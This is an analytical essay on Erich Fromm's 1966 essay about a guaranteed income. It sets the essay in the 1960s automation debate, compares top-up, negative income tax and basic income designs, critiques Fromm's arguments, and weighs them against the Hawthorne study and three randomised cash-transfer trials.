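# Erich Fromm's 1966 essay on the psychological aspects of a guaranteed income

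## The 1966 book and the dispute over automation

*The Psychological Aspects of the Guaranteed Income* (1966) is a short essay by Erich Fromm, a German-born psychoanalyst and democratic socialist. Fromm argued that an unconditional income could make people much freer, because through most of history anyone who refused the work on offer faced starvation. He thought industrial countries were becoming rich enough to remove that threat. But he expected the full effect only if people also changed how they consumed, what they valued and how they practised democracy.

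Fromm wrote the essay for *The Guaranteed Income: Next Step in Economic Evolution?*, an anthology edited by the economist Robert Theobald. The book grew out of a dispute over whether computers would soon leave large numbers of people without jobs, and Fromm shared some premises with one side.

Fromm himself started from psychology. In *The Sane Society* (1955) he set out the idea of social character, meaning the traits that most members of a society share because its economy requires them. One of his examples is punctuality, which industry needs from its workers. Fromm thought force could not have made people punctual, because the specialised tasks of modern industry need free workers. He also thought that if people had to decide each morning whether to be on time, too many would choose to stay in bed. So punctuality had to become an inner drive, which parents then passed on to their children.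 This works while the economy stays roughly the same, but Fromm expected the old traits to start breaking up the society when conditions changed and character lagged behind.

### Three kinds of payment

In the 1960s, a guaranteed income meant a state promise that nobody's income would fall below a set minimum, whether or not they worked. Designs differed in ways that could strongly affect whether people kept their jobs.

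The crudest design is a top-up. The journalist Henry Hazlitt gave an example in *Income Without Work* (1966), an article attacking Theobald's book, written for the free-market Foundation for Economic Education. The official poverty line for a family of four was then $3,130 a year. A father who earns $2,500 receives a cheque for the remaining $630. If he quits, he receives the whole $3,130, so his job adds nothing to the family's income.

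A negative income tax avoids this by reducing the payment by only part of each extra dollar earned. If *G* is the guarantee, *E* the family's earnings and *t* the share of each dollar that the state takes back, the payment is *G* − *tE*, which reaches zero when earnings reach *G*/*t*. If *t* is one half, the same father gets $1,880 on top of his wages, and the payments stop only at earnings of $6,260. The economist Milton Friedman favoured this method because, as a reviewer in The New York Review of Books explained in December 1966, it supplements the incomes of the poor without giving the government any say in how they spend the money.

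A universal basic income is a regular cash payment to every member of a population, with no means test or work requirement, which people keep on top of whatever they earn. Hazlitt predicted something like it, as a warning. He said that people just above the minimum would complain, and that the only "fair" stopping place would be to pay everybody the full amount.

The table gives a family's total yearly income under each design, before the taxes that would pay for it. For simplicity, the family counts as one recipient, although a real basic income goes to each person.

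| Earnings | Top-up to $3,130 | Negative income tax, *t* = ½ | Basic income of $3,130 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $3,130 | $3,130 | $3,130 |
| $2,500 | $3,130 | $4,380 | $5,630 |
| $3,500 | $3,500 | $4,880 | $6,630 |
| $8,000 | $8,000 | $8,000 | $11,130 |

### Theobald's book

Theobald was born in India and grew up in Britain, and according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Robert Theobald*, he liked to call himself a "radical economist". In 1963 he investigated automation for the magazine The Nation. *This Week in 'Nation' History*, the magazine's later retrospective on the piece, quotes his forecast that no conceivable rate of economic growth would keep unemployment from rising. He thought retraining and unemployment insurance would not help much, and he wanted every citizen to receive an unconditional allotment of money.

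The anthology's stated purpose was likewise to "break the link between jobs and income", by making a guaranteed income a constitutional right. Every citizen, and anyone who had lived in the United States for five consecutive years, would be entitled to an income from the federal government large enough to live on with dignity. No agency or court could suspend or limit the payments. Theobald's reason was that a government able to withdraw a person's income would have power over that person's liberty and even life, a concern close to Fromm's worry about starvation.

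The advocates were less definite about the amount. Hazlitt's article put the range at $3,000 to $6,000 a year for a family of four. One contributor estimated the yearly cost at $11 billion for a guarantee of $3,000 and $38 billion for one of $5,000. Hazlitt objected, correctly, that these estimates were based on everybody continuing to earn as much as before. If the payments led people to work less, the cost would be higher.

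Ten people contributed, and Theobald wrote three of the pieces. The media theorist Marshall McLuhan wrote *Guaranteed Income in the Electric Age*, and the anthropologist Conrad Arensberg wrote *Cultural Change and the Guaranteed Income*. Other chapters dealt with the supply of jobs in a computer-run economy and the government's responsibility for people's incomes. The reviewer for Kirkus Reviews found Fromm hopeful that people could cope with a guaranteed income and the ecologist William Vogt doubtful.

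### The Triple Revolution

Two years before the anthology, Theobald signed a better-known document. In March 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964) sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum on upheavals in weapons, human rights and production. The signatories included the chemist Linus Pauling, the economist Gunnar Myrdal and Michael Harrington, whose writing on poverty was widely read. Fromm's name is not on the list. More than five hundred newspapers and magazines covered the memorandum within about a year, according to *To get the whole world out of bed*, an article in the journal Modern Age.

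The signatories cared most about the upheaval in production they called cybernation, in which computers were combined with self-regulating machines. They expected it to yield almost unlimited output with less and less human labour. In their account, most people get the right to consume by holding a job, so when machines displace them they fall back on small benefits and buy little. Firms then stop making the goods these people would have bought, and more workers lose their jobs, so a country can have idle factories while families go hungry.

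As evidence, the committee cited an unemployment rate that had stayed at or above 5.5% so far that decade. The rate was about 15% among teenagers and about 30% among black teenagers. The committee argued that the true position was worse because the official count leaves out anyone who has given up looking for work. It estimated that more than eight million people wanted work and had none, twice the official number. It proposed an adequate income for every individual and family "as a matter of right", with public works, housing and teacher training to ease the transition.

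Theobald signed, but he and James Boggs, a car worker and author, dissented from the transition programme in a footnote. They held that machines would take any new conventional jobs too, so creating such jobs was a remedy suited to the old economy of scarcity. The White House replied politely, listing the steps the president had already taken.

### Three views of the timetable

Unemployment fell from 5.0% in August 1964 to 3.8% in February 1966, according to the economics blog Conversable Economist (2014). An exchange began in March 1966, when the economist Robert Heilbroner reviewed books by Theobald and by Herbert Simon, a social scientist who later won the Nobel Prize in economics.

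Simon expected the average family to earn $28,000 a year, in 1966 dollars, soon after 2000. *Automation Anxiety* (2013), an article on the period, quotes Heilbroner's reply. He extended the same 3% growth rate to get $112,000 by 2045 and $224,000 after a century, and asked whether people would stop wanting more long before then.

Simon answered in a letter that The New York Review of Books printed on May 26. He agreed that machines had pushed workers out of farming and manufacturing, but said they had not pushed them out of the labour market. After half a century of technical progress at nearly the current pace, unemployment was below 4% and dropping. He concluded that economic institutions, not technology, determine how many people have jobs. He trusted people to think of sensible ways to spend the $112,000, and argued that the world's problems for the next two generations would be problems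 of scarcity.

He made a sharper point in *The Automation Bogy*, an article for the magazine Dissent. He noted that the alarmists predicted people would gorge themselves on abundance, but also that they would have no jobs and so be unable to buy food. The Triple Revolution committee had an answer to this, since its complaint was precisely that plentiful goods did not reach people without wages.

In his reply in The New York Review of Books, Heilbroner accepted Simon's account of the past but disputed whether it would continue. He argued that displaced workers had found jobs in services because richer customers wanted more services and because machines had been slow to spread into that work. He expected machines to take over more of it. He thought people would then need public jobs, shorter hours or both, even if demand kept growing. He also guessed that total demand would reach a ceiling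 in 50 to 75 years, between 2016 and 2041. Until then he backed guaranteed incomes only for the poor, because he feared that anything wider would damage the market system.

Theobald (1966) rejected this. He wrote that a child then in Head Start, the new federal preschool programme, would go to college in a world so changed that it would startle even radicals, which implied a transformation within about fifteen years. He also accused Heilbroner of straddling two positions, with some grounds, since Heilbroner had dismissed the guaranteed income in 1963 and later signed the Triple Revolution memorandum. Heilbroner replied that they had only ever disagreed about the time-scale.

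### The commission's answer

Congress had meanwhile asked for an official view from the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress, whose fourteen members included the union leader Walter Reuther, the head of IBM and the economist Robert Solow. In its February 1966 report, *Technology and the American Economy*, the commission rejected both complacency and the idea that the country was on the verge of a "glut of productivity" that would make paid employment obsolete. Output per hour of work in the private economy had grown by about 2% a year before 1947 and by 3.2% a year since, which was a real acceleration but not a sharp break.

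The commissioners wrote that "technology eliminates jobs, not work". In their account, unemployment would fall only if total output grew faster than the labour force and productivity combined, less any fall in working hours. The commission's chairman expected the labour force to grow by about 1.9% a year. Productivity across the whole economy, including government, was rising by 2.8% a year, and yearly hours were falling by 0.3 or 0.4%, so output had to grow by a little over 4% a year to hold unemployment steady. It grew by 2.4% a year between 1953 and 1960, and unemployment rose. After 1960 it grew by slightly more than 4.5% a year, and unemployment fell.

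This is strong evidence against Theobald's 1963 forecast, since growth had just brought unemployment down. It is weaker evidence against Heilbroner's, which was for the next century, because the commission's mandate was to look only ten years ahead.

The reviewer in The New York Review of Books that December used the history of horses to argue that past job growth does not guarantee future jobs. The number of horses in the United States rose until 1910, when some twenty million were at work, and a commission on their prospects in 1907 could have reported steady growth in jobs and in oats per horse. Cars, trucks and tractors then replaced them, and no amount of extra spending would have saved their jobs. Horses that owned shares, the reviewer noted, would have done well. The reviewer therefore thought the real issue was how income is divided between workers and owners, and added that minimum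 income payments could by themselves offset any loss to labour.

The commissioners reached a similar remedy by different reasoning. They recommended a minimum family income and asked Congress to study a negative income tax. One reason was that the existing welfare system, like Hazlitt's top-up, already cut a family's benefit by a dollar for each dollar it earned. They also wanted the government to act as employer of last resort, which Theobald's plan to separate income from jobs did not call for.

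Fromm wrote in 1966 that there was already no work for "an ever-increasing sector of the population". According to official figures, this was wrong about the United States at the time. But he used the claim only to set aside part of the objection that people would stop working. His case for freedom does not depend on it, because that case requires a society rich enough to keep everyone from starving, and a society can be that rich while nearly everyone has a job.

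### Fromm's proposal of 1955

Fromm had made the proposal eleven years earlier in *The Sane Society*, on grounds that had little to do with automation. He called for a "universal subsistence guarantee". Western countries already supported the unemployed, the sick and the old, and he thought it only one step further to support people who were none of these. Any citizen could claim enough to live on without giving a reason. A worker could quit a job, or spend a year or two at forty training for a new one. A wife could leave an unhappy marriage, and an adolescent could get away from a destructive father.

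Fromm argued that an agreement between employer and worker is free only if both can refuse it, and that a worker who will otherwise go hungry cannot refuse. With a guaranteed income, employers would have to make jobs attractive enough for people to want them. Fromm credited the art historian Meyer Schapiro with pointing out to him that Bertrand Russell had suggested the same thing earlier.

Fromm wanted a time limit on the guaranteed income, "let us say two years", to avoid encouraging a neurotic refusal of all social obligation. He also expected few claimants: some especially gifted people, some in a temporary conflict, and some neurotics with no interest in work. On that assumption, he put the cost at hardly more than large states had spent on maintaining their armies, excluding weapons. He offered no survey or trial to support his guess about the number of claimants, though he thought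 careful research could produce an estimate.

The 1966 essay refers to this proposal in its first footnote but drops the two-year limit. Fromm now held that no condition, not even usefulness to society, could restrict the right to live.

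## What the essay argues

Fromm begins with what has kept people from acting freely. One cause is force, ultimately the rulers' power to kill dissenters, but he considers the threat of starvation more important. He argues that "He who does not work shall not eat" has been the rule through most of history, including in both capitalist countries and the Soviet Union.

According to Fromm, the threat changes how people act, and they also learn to think and feel in ways that stop them from wanting to act differently. *The Sane Society* gives the example of an employee who cannot risk dismissal and so becomes afraid of the boss, avoids answering back and tries to please.

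Fromm blames the threat of starvation on low productivity more than on the greed of the rich. There was never enough for everybody, so a small group took what it wanted and told the others that God or Nature had arranged things that way. If scarcity causes the threat, abundance makes it possible to end it. Fromm writes of "the era of economic abundance" and never uses the word "automation".

Abundance alone does not end the threat of hunger. By Fromm's own account, the United States was already fairly rich in 1966, yet people still had to work or go hungry. In the essay, he attributes this to habits of mind left over from poorer times. In 1955 he had also pointed to a conflict of interest, since owners who use their capital to make others accept bad conditions have good reason to distrust a guaranteed minimum. The essay omits this conflict, which makes resistance to a guaranteed income look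 more like a misunderstanding than it probably was.

Fromm argues that with a guaranteed income, people could refuse a bad job, learn a new trade, or leave a husband or a family. He had used largely the same examples in 1955. He adds that people would lose their fear only if they also faced no political threat for what they thought and said, so a dictatorship that paid everyone an income would not make them free.

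### The right to live, and the change of mind

Fromm's other argument, from an unconditional right to live, does not depend on good consequences as the earlier ones do. He took this right to cover food, shelter, medical care and education. The sociologist Lynn Chancer argues that a guaranteed income follows easily from Fromm's humanist philosophy as a whole, and this passage supports that reading. But Fromm defends the right mainly by appealing to its deep roots in Western religious and humanist tradition. The rule that anyone unwilling to work should not eat comes from the same tradition, in a New Testament letter that bears Paul's name. The passage offers little argument against the view that society may ask for something in return.

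As a psychoanalyst, Fromm was most interested in the change from a psychology of scarcity to one of abundance. He held that scarcity produces anxiety, envy and egotism, while abundance produces initiative, faith in life and solidarity. He thought most people in industrial countries still had a psychology of scarcity because character changes more slowly than the economy, and that this lag was why many could not even understand the idea of a guaranteed income. This explanation treats disagreement as a symptom a little too readily, since someone can understand the proposal and oppose it because of the cost.

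Fromm thought free time alone would not make people happy. If a guaranteed income came with much shorter hours, people would have to face questions that work had let them avoid, such as what they believe in and what their lives are for. Those who could not face them would go "half mad" from boredom, whether they felt it or covered it up. He had noted in *The Sane Society* that working hours had fallen by about half in a century, and that people mostly tried to kill the time they had gained.

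### The fear of losing $15,000

Fromm answers the objection that people would stop working, then raises one he finds harder. Someone who earns $15,000 a year may fear dismissal as much as someone who would go hungry, and a guarantee at the poverty line of $3,130 would replace only about a fifth of that salary. If this objection holds, Fromm writes, a guaranteed income would free the large majority but not the middle and upper classes.

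His answer depends on a character type he named homo consumens, the modern person who consumes without limit to cover inner emptiness. This person consumes books, lectures and art as well as cigarettes, liquor and travel. As clinical evidence, Fromm cited some patients who overeat, overdrink or overbuy when they are depressed or anxious. He thought industry had produced the type because it needed mass consumption and used advertising to stimulate it, and that the type then made ever-growing consumption seem like common sense.

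Fromm argued that people who always want to consume more, whom he called Homo consumens, experience scarcity however much they own, because no economy can supply unlimited goods to everyone. Those living on a guaranteed income would feel frustrated and worthless beside those who could buy more, and those who earned more would still fear losing their higher income. He concluded that without a change in consumption, a guaranteed income would solve some economic and social problems but would not have the "radical effect" it should.

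A simpler explanation of the $15,000 earner's fear is that a family that loses four-fifths of its income may have to sell its house and take a child out of college. People can dread that without being greedy. If this explains much of the fear, changing people's character would reduce it less than Fromm hoped, and generous unemployment insurance might do more.

Fromm had some evidence that wealth does not bring contentment. *The Sane Society* lists suicide rates for 1946, ranging from 3.7 per 100,000 adults in Ireland to 15.5 in the United States and 35 in Denmark. Fromm suspected that prosperous middle-class life left people intensely bored. He rightly conceded that the figures proved nothing by themselves. Ireland, Italy and Spain were strongly Catholic as well as poorer, so religion could account for part of the difference.

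### Optimal consumption

Fromm's remedy was to move from maximal to optimal consumption, meaning enough private goods for a good life. Industry would make less for individual buyers and more for public services such as schools, theatres, libraries, parks, hospitals, public transport and housing. He also wanted to drastically reduce advertising that whets people's appetites, and he admitted in a footnote that neither change was likely without a great deal of state intervention.

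Fromm expected free public services to reduce greed because, he claimed, people are greedy for things they take for themselves but not for services that are free to everyone. He wrote that "it can be shown," but he did not show it. The claim also fits badly with his description of homo consumens, who devours books, lectures and art, which libraries and theatres provide. If people can consume lectures as greedily as cigarettes, making lectures free and public will not make them less greedy.

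New Compass' *Should the Left support a Basic Income?* (2016), a sympathetic commentary on the essay, also rejects a simple contrast between good collective consumption and bad individual consumption, because many private products free people from toil. But it agrees with Fromm's main concern that a basic income could give people just enough money to keep buying, and so preserve the kind of consumption he wanted to end.

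Fromm also suggested a progressive tax on consumption above a threshold. He gave no rates, but if the tax started at 50% on spending above $10,000 a year, a household that spent $9,000 would pay nothing and one that spent $12,000 would pay $1,000. The rate would rise at higher levels of spending, and savings would not be taxed. Such a tax makes high consumption more expensive without officials deciding which purchases are bad, so it is less intrusive than most of his other ideas.

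In another footnote, Fromm wrote that at least 20% of Americans lived at a level of scarcity and most of humanity lived barely above starvation. He agreed that they needed to consume more, but he feared that poor countries would make maximal consumption their goal and keep pursuing it after they had enough.

### Free bread

Fromm's most original proposal is free consumption, which would make certain basic goods free to all. People could walk into any bakery and take as much bread as they liked, and the state would pay the bakery. Fromm thought greedy people would take too much at first but soon stop, just as people given free sweets soon stop overeating them.

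An invented example shows what free bread would cost. A family spends $1 a week on four loaves at 25 cents each. When bread becomes free, the family takes eight loaves and lets half go stale, but after a few weeks it settles at five. The state pays the bakery $1.25 a week for these loaves and recovers the money through taxes, so the average family pays $1.25 in tax instead of $1 at the counter. The real extra cost to the country is one loaf a week per family. In return, a person with no money can eat without an official asking why they aren't working.

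This argument is sound for goods that people want only in limited amounts. *Erich Fromm and Free Access*, an article from the Socialist Party of Great Britain, compares free bread to tap water, which people do not hoard. The party objects that Fromm did not go far enough, because a state that pays bakeries still uses money, which the party wants to abolish. But Fromm's payment rule has a flaw. The state would pay bakeries for all the bread they produce, not just the bread people take, so a bakery could earn more by baking loaves nobody wants.

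Fromm wanted to extend the idea to milk, vegetables, clothing, transport and eventually housing. But he proposed a fixed allowance of clothing, perhaps one suit, three shirts and six pairs of socks a year, rather than letting people take as much as they liked. For housing, young people would get sleeping halls, and older people or married couples would get one small room. These rations suggest that Fromm doubted demand would level off for everything.

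Fromm saw free goods as a possible replacement for cash payments and thought the state could in theory introduce them within the existing system. By 1968, however, he considered them realistic only in a much more advanced society, according to *Erich Fromms Verständnis von Arbeit und sein Vorschlag für ein Grundeinkommen* (Widerström, 2010), which surveys the proposal across Fromm's books.

### Three conditions, and the state as mother

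Fromm expected a guaranteed income to have its full effect only if three other changes came with it. People would have to give up the habits of homo consumens and become active and productive. They would need a humanist outlook, with or without belief in God. Democracy would also have to extend much further, in workplaces as well as in government.

The last condition addresses a danger Fromm saw in his own proposal, that a state that feeds everyone could become a "mother goddess" with dictatorial qualities. The image comes from his view of history. In *The Sane Society* he describes early farming peoples who worshipped fertility goddesses and felt like children at a mother's breast, and he treats breaking that tie as the beginning of freedom. A population that depended on the state for food might return to that childlike dependence.

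Fromm's safeguard was a new lower house made up of hundreds of thousands of small groups, which his 1955 book describes in detail. Each group would have about five hundred members, from one neighbourhood or workplace, and would meet perhaps once a month. A politically independent agency would supply the facts. The groups would discuss the main questions and vote, and through their combined votes they would share power with an elected parliament. Fromm left open how the votes would become law.

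New Compass doubts that a guaranteed income would give the state as much power as Fromm feared, because a state that pays everyone automatically has much less power than one that attaches conditions to welfare and checks whether claimants obey them. This seems right about cash, especially if the constitution protects the payments, as Theobald wanted. The argument is weaker when applied to the rest of Fromm's programme, because a government that allots rooms and shirts, restricts advertising and redirects industry has many more ways to reward and punish people. His remedies for greed therefore need the democratic safeguard more than the income does.

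### Whether the argument is circular

Fromm first argues that a guaranteed income would free people from fear and help them move from a psychology of scarcity to one of abundance. He later argues that the income cannot have its full effect until people stop being *homo consumens*. The income therefore seems to depend on a change in character that it is supposed to help bring about.

Fear of hunger and greed for goods are different traits with different causes, and a guaranteed income could relieve the fear without reducing the greed. This distinction removes part of the difficulty, and Fromm nearly makes it when he allows that the large majority would be freer in any case.

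Fromm replied more fully in *The Sane Society*, where he argued that economic, political and cultural changes must come at the same time. He drew on psychotherapy, where a patient who needs to submit to authority usually finds domineering bosses, who reinforce that need. Insight alone will not cure such a patient, who must also change the situation and the values that support it. Fromm thought societies worked the same way, and that great movements had failed because they changed only one thing. Christianity preached spiritual renewal and neglected the social order, the Enlightenment concentrated on political equality, and Marxism concentrated on the economy.

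This removes the logical circle, because two changes can strengthen each other before either is complete. But Fromm also claimed that progress in one sphere alone is destructive to progress in all of them. His own book contains a counterexample, Britain's health service, which he praised because people there no longer had to fear illness as a catastrophe. He ranked it with the introduction of public education. This single reform did good by removing a fear, as a guaranteed income could, even though he thought the country's basic relations of work had not changed.

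Fromm's demand for simultaneous change also makes his larger theory hard to test. An experiment that hands out money leaves advertising, schools and parliament as they were. If the recipients remain anxious and envious, a defender of Fromm can reply that the other changes were missing. The smaller claim, that people with a secure income will leave bad jobs and bad marriages, is easier to test because it does not depend on those changes.

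### Who decides which needs are good?

Optimal consumption requires somebody to decide how much is enough. Fromm defined good needs as those that make people more alive, awake, productive and sensitive, and bad needs as those that weaken these powers. He pointed out that everyone already makes this distinction for drug addiction and alcoholism. He thought a country as rich as the United States should find it easy to work out both a decent minimum and "the limits for maximal consumption", but he did not say who would do this.

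The philosopher Herbert Marcuse, once Fromm's colleague at the Institute for Social Research in Frankfurt, also distinguished true needs from false ones that outside interests impose. Kellner (1983), in *Critical Theory, Commodities and the Consumer Society*, objected that theories in this tradition tend to picture consumers as helpless and passive. He argued that advertising can also hurt business, because workers who want more goods fight for higher wages. His objection applies to Fromm too, who wrote that the individual "wants what he is conditioned to want".

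Ten years after the essay, in *To Have or to Be?*, Fromm (1976) ruled out forcing citizens to consume what the state thinks best, even if the state is right. He wrote that forced restriction would only make them hungrier for goods. He proposed a panel of psychologists, anthropologists, philosophers, theologians and consumer representatives, loosely modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration, which judges whether foods and drugs are harmful. Unlike that agency, the panel would only issue guidelines for citizens to discuss. The government could subsidise desirable goods until they became profitable, and all changes would need majority consent.

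This is much less paternalistic than a state limit on consumption, because the standard is what people would want once they had good information and had talked it over, rather than what experts prefer. Fromm applied the same standard to politics and distrusted opinion polls because they record views that people have not thought through.

Fromm did not stick to it consistently. He was sure in advance that people would discover that most consumption makes them passive and that their craving for speed and novelty is a flight from themselves. He also recommended consumer strikes, citing as one advantage that 20% of buyers could force changes without waiting for 51% to agree. But if a fifth of drivers changed the car industry this way, the other four-fifths would have to live with the result. A panel that rates goods would also face the problem of the greedy lecture-goer again, because on Fromm's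 theory the harm often lies in how a person uses them.

### What Fromm left open

In the essay, Fromm did not specify how large the guaranteed income should be or how to pay for it. Widerström points out that Fromm's books give no sums or detailed costing either. In 1968 Fromm wanted the income to be clearly below the lowest wage, so that workers would not resent it, and wanted wages to rise considerably at the same time. In 1976 he expected the scheme to cost less than existing welfare, partly through savings on administration, illness and crime, but he offered no calculation.

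The essay doesn't specify whether the payment should be a top-up, a negative income tax or a universal basic income. The choice would matter much more to a worker who wants to work half as much than to one who quits outright.

Some of Fromm's examples require the state to pay each person separately. He promised that a wife would be free to leave her husband, but if the household receives one payment and the husband controls it, she gains nothing until she can claim her own. The adolescent in his other example would also need a separate payment, and Fromm did not say at what age it should start.

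## Would people still work, and would they be freer?

Fromm took seriously the most obvious objection to a guaranteed income, that people would stop working. He replied that people work for pride, recognition and enjoyment as well as money. Scientists and artists, for example, do outstanding work out of interest or a desire for fame. He saw that a critic could dismiss them as unusually gifted, so he added the effort that ordinary people put into sports and hobbies. He also mentioned the old Prussian civil service, whose officials earned little but were famously efficient and honest because they cared about honour, loyalty and duty.

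Most of these examples show that people like to be active, but not that they would do the jobs a society needs. Someone who trains hard with a football team may still refuse to clean drains. The Prussian officials did necessary work, but they drew a salary for it.

Another of Fromm's examples weakens his case that people would still work. In pre-industrial societies, he wrote, a carpenter wanted to earn enough for his traditional standard of living and refused to work for more. Suppose this carpenter needs $60 a month and earns $3 a day, so he works twenty days. If the state gives him $30 a month, he will work only ten days, and if it gives him $60, he will stop working. Fromm was right that higher pay does not always produce more work, but a person who wants a fixed income has good reason to work less when the state provides part of it.

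Fromm also made two testable forecasts. He thought people might enjoy a month or two off, but that the great majority would then "beg to work", with or without pay. He expected misuse of the income to fade quickly. Both forecasts depend on his view that human beings are not lazy by nature and suffer when inactive. He said research on child development and mental illness offered abundant data for this view, but he cited none of it and asked for a systematic study of "laziness as disease".

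Fromm also thought that modern people are so bored by their work that they long to be idle. This makes his view that people want to work hard to disprove, because if recipients stayed at home for years, he could blame their dull jobs.

### The Hawthorne factory

Fromm cited only one workplace study, conducted at Western Electric's Hawthorne plant in Chicago. In 1927 researchers began observing five women who assembled relays, a kind of electrical switch, in a separate test room. Over the next five years they varied the women's rest breaks and working hours, and output rose. Elton Mayo, a Harvard professor who helped interpret the results, credited better human relations at work. In Fromm's version, the women produced more, and even became healthier, because they had become interested, active participants in the experiment.

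But the company had also changed how it paid the women. Their bonus at first depended on the output of a large department, but after the experiment's first two periods it depended on the output of their own group of five. A woman who works harder receives about a hundredth of the extra bonus she creates in a department of a hundred, and a fifth of it in a group of five. The company tried the same change on another five women, and their hourly output rose by 12.6%. When the company restored the old scheme, their output fell below its starting level.

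The company also replaced two of the original five women partway through, because managers disliked their attitude when they were asked to work harder. The two were not the slowest workers in the group. In 1967 Alex Carey argued that this replacement was a key part of the experiment, and that the evidence did not support Mayo's conclusions. *The Hawthorne Experiments* (Franke and Kaul, 1978) was the first published statistical analysis of the original records. It found that the replacement of the two women, the start of the Great Depression and scheduled rest explained most of the variation in output, and that the new pay scheme had only a minor effect on the main group.

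Franke and Kaul had only 23 periods and no comparison group. Their measure of "managerial discipline" just separates the periods before the replacement from those after it, so it cannot show whether the remaining women were frightened or the new ones were better at the job. Jones (1990), in *Worker Interdependence and Output*, disputed that outside factors are enough to explain the results.

The study is too weak to support Fromm's argument, and all the women in it were working for wages anyway. If Franke and Kaul are right about the Depression, it even counts against his argument, because the women worked harder when losing a job became more dangerous. Fromm wanted to abolish the fear of that danger.

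### Who would take the unpleasant jobs?

William Vogt, an ecologist who wrote for the same anthology, thought that people who expected everyone to keep working "seem to have lived sheltered lives". He pointed out that it was already hard to find anyone to shine shoes, wash cars, cut brush or carry bags at a station. Millions of service jobs were vacant, and he believed that many people preferred a small welfare payment to taking one. He asked who would do this work once everybody could live without working.

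Hazlitt quoted Vogt with approval. In Hazlitt's top-up example, a father who earned $2,500 from nasty, irregular work could quit and lose nothing. Hazlitt also imagined a neighbour who earns $3,500 and notices that he is only $370 better off for a year's work than a man who went fishing and received the guaranteed $3,130. Hazlitt predicted "idleness on a huge scale".

His arithmetic is correct, but it applies only to a top-up. Under a negative income tax that withdraws 50 cents per dollar earned, the father's job adds $1,250 to his family's income. Under a universal basic income, it adds the full $2,500. If he works 2,000 hours a year, he gains nothing per hour under the top-up, about 63 cents under the negative income tax and $1.25 under the basic income. Under the same three schemes, the neighbour gains $370, $1,750 and $3,500 a year.

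These figures leave out the taxes that pay for the scheme, and including them can remove the difference between the last two designs. Suppose the government funds everyone's basic income with a 50% tax on all earnings. The father then has $3,130 plus half of $2,500, or $4,380, the same as under the negative income tax. Hazlitt accepted that a negative income tax would do less damage than a top-up, but he expected voters to demand a higher guarantee once they had accepted the principle. He also expected the taxes to discourage people who earned more.

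Fromm left the design of the guaranteed income open, so he had no specific answer to Hazlitt. His answer to Vogt was that employers would have to make bad jobs more attractive. Some would raise wages, and customers would then pay more to have their shoes shined or shine their own. That is a real cost, but Vogt's argument holds only if poor people ought to bear it by taking the jobs at the old wage.

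Good design removes only part of the objection. Even if a payment doesn't change what people gain from an hour's work, they may choose to work less because they have more money, as the carpenter did. Economists call this an income effect, and experiments are needed to measure its size.

### Three experiments

In the 1970s the US government tested a negative income tax on families in Seattle and Denver. Two recent trials paid a fixed sum on top of earnings, as a universal basic income would. The first was an American trial led by the research organisation OpenResearch. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024; results revised January 2026) evaluated it. The charity Mein Grundeinkommen ("My Basic Income") paid for the other, the Pilotprojekt Grundeinkommen in Germany. *Basic income and labor supply* (Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues, 2025) studied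 its effects on work, and *Cash Transfers, Mental Health and Agency* (Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues, 2025) studied its effects on well-being.

| | Seattle–Denver | OpenResearch | Pilotprojekt Grundeinkommen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | Guarantee of $3,800 to $5,600 a year for a family of four, shrinking as earnings rose | $1,000 a month | €1,200 a month |
| Length | Three or five years for most families | Three years, from November 2020 | Three years, from spring 2021 |
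| Participants | About 4,800 families, including the comparison group | 1,000 recipients; 2,000 others received $50 a month | 107 recipients; 1,580 others received no monthly payment |
| Who took part | Low-income families | People aged 21 to 40 in Texas and Illinois, with household incomes up to three times the poverty line | People aged 21 to 40 living alone, with net incomes of €1,100 to €2,600 a month |

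In all three, the researchers assigned people to the groups at random, so later differences between the groups should mostly come from the payments.

### How much less people worked

The Seattle–Denver payments led husbands to cut their hours by roughly a tenth, wives by roughly a fifth and single mothers by somewhat more. These families had two reasons to work less, since they had more money and kept less of each extra dollar they earned.

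The American trial of the 2020s removed the second reason, and the reduction in work was smaller. Vivalt and colleagues found that recipients worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the comparison group, and their partners cut back by a similar amount. Recipients were also 4.1 percentage points less likely to have a job. For each dollar a household received from the trial, its other income fell by about 28 cents. People spent the free time mostly on leisure, and the researchers ruled out even small increases in childcare or job search.

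In Germany, Bernhard and colleagues found almost no difference in employment, and a reduction in working hours of about 1.3 a week that could easily be due to chance. Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues (2026) kept these conclusions in an updated version. The German and American estimates of hours are nearly the same, even though the German result seems to support Fromm and the American one to contradict him. The German trial had far fewer recipients, so it could not distinguish a small reduction from none. Its margin of error on employment, about five percentage points either way, includes the American result.

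Neither trial produced anything like the mass idleness Hazlitt predicted, although neither tested the top-up he attacked. At the end of the American trial, 72% of recipients had jobs, compared with 74% of the comparison group, according to OpenResearch's *Key Findings*. The 4.1-point estimate is based on a different measure of employment.

Fromm's forecast that misuse would soon fade was less accurate, if working less counts as misuse. In the American trial, the reduction in work grew during the second and third years. It began to shrink only near the end, when the payments were about to stop and recipients were looking harder for jobs. Spells without work lasted 8.6 months on average instead of 7.8. That average could include a few people who stayed out of work for much longer.

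His claim that people would beg to work is harder to judge. The American payment raised household income by about 40%, and the average household had three members, so most households still needed wages. The German payment is a better test, because €1,200 was close to the poverty line for a person living alone. Recipients could have lived on it frugally for three years, and nearly all of those with jobs kept them. They may have enjoyed their work, but they may also have wanted more than a frugal life or worried about finding a job afterwards.

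### Did they leave bad jobs?

Fromm mainly promised freedom, and working a little less is a modest form of it. He also expected people to refuse bad jobs and learn new trades, but the trials provide little support for this.

Vivalt and colleagues asked detailed questions about pay, benefits, stability and daily life at work, and found no improvement in the quality of recipients' jobs. They could rule out an average wage gain of more than 58 cents an hour. Recipients were more likely to have applied for a job recently but sent fewer applications, which could mean they were choosier or trying less hard. The payments had no clear effect on education, although the estimates were larger for people in their twenties.

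Recipients did not change jobs more often, although the German researchers had expected them to. They sent about one job application every six months, compared with one and a half in the comparison group. The survey also asked how large a pay cut people would accept before quitting, which comes close to measuring Fromm's freedom to refuse. Both groups answered just under 11%.

Training is a similar case. When the German results came out in April 2025, the Frankfurt School of Finance and Management, where one of the researchers works, said that many recipients were continuing their education. The paper by Bernhard and colleagues shows an increase of about three percentage points, which is too small to distinguish from chance in a group of 107.

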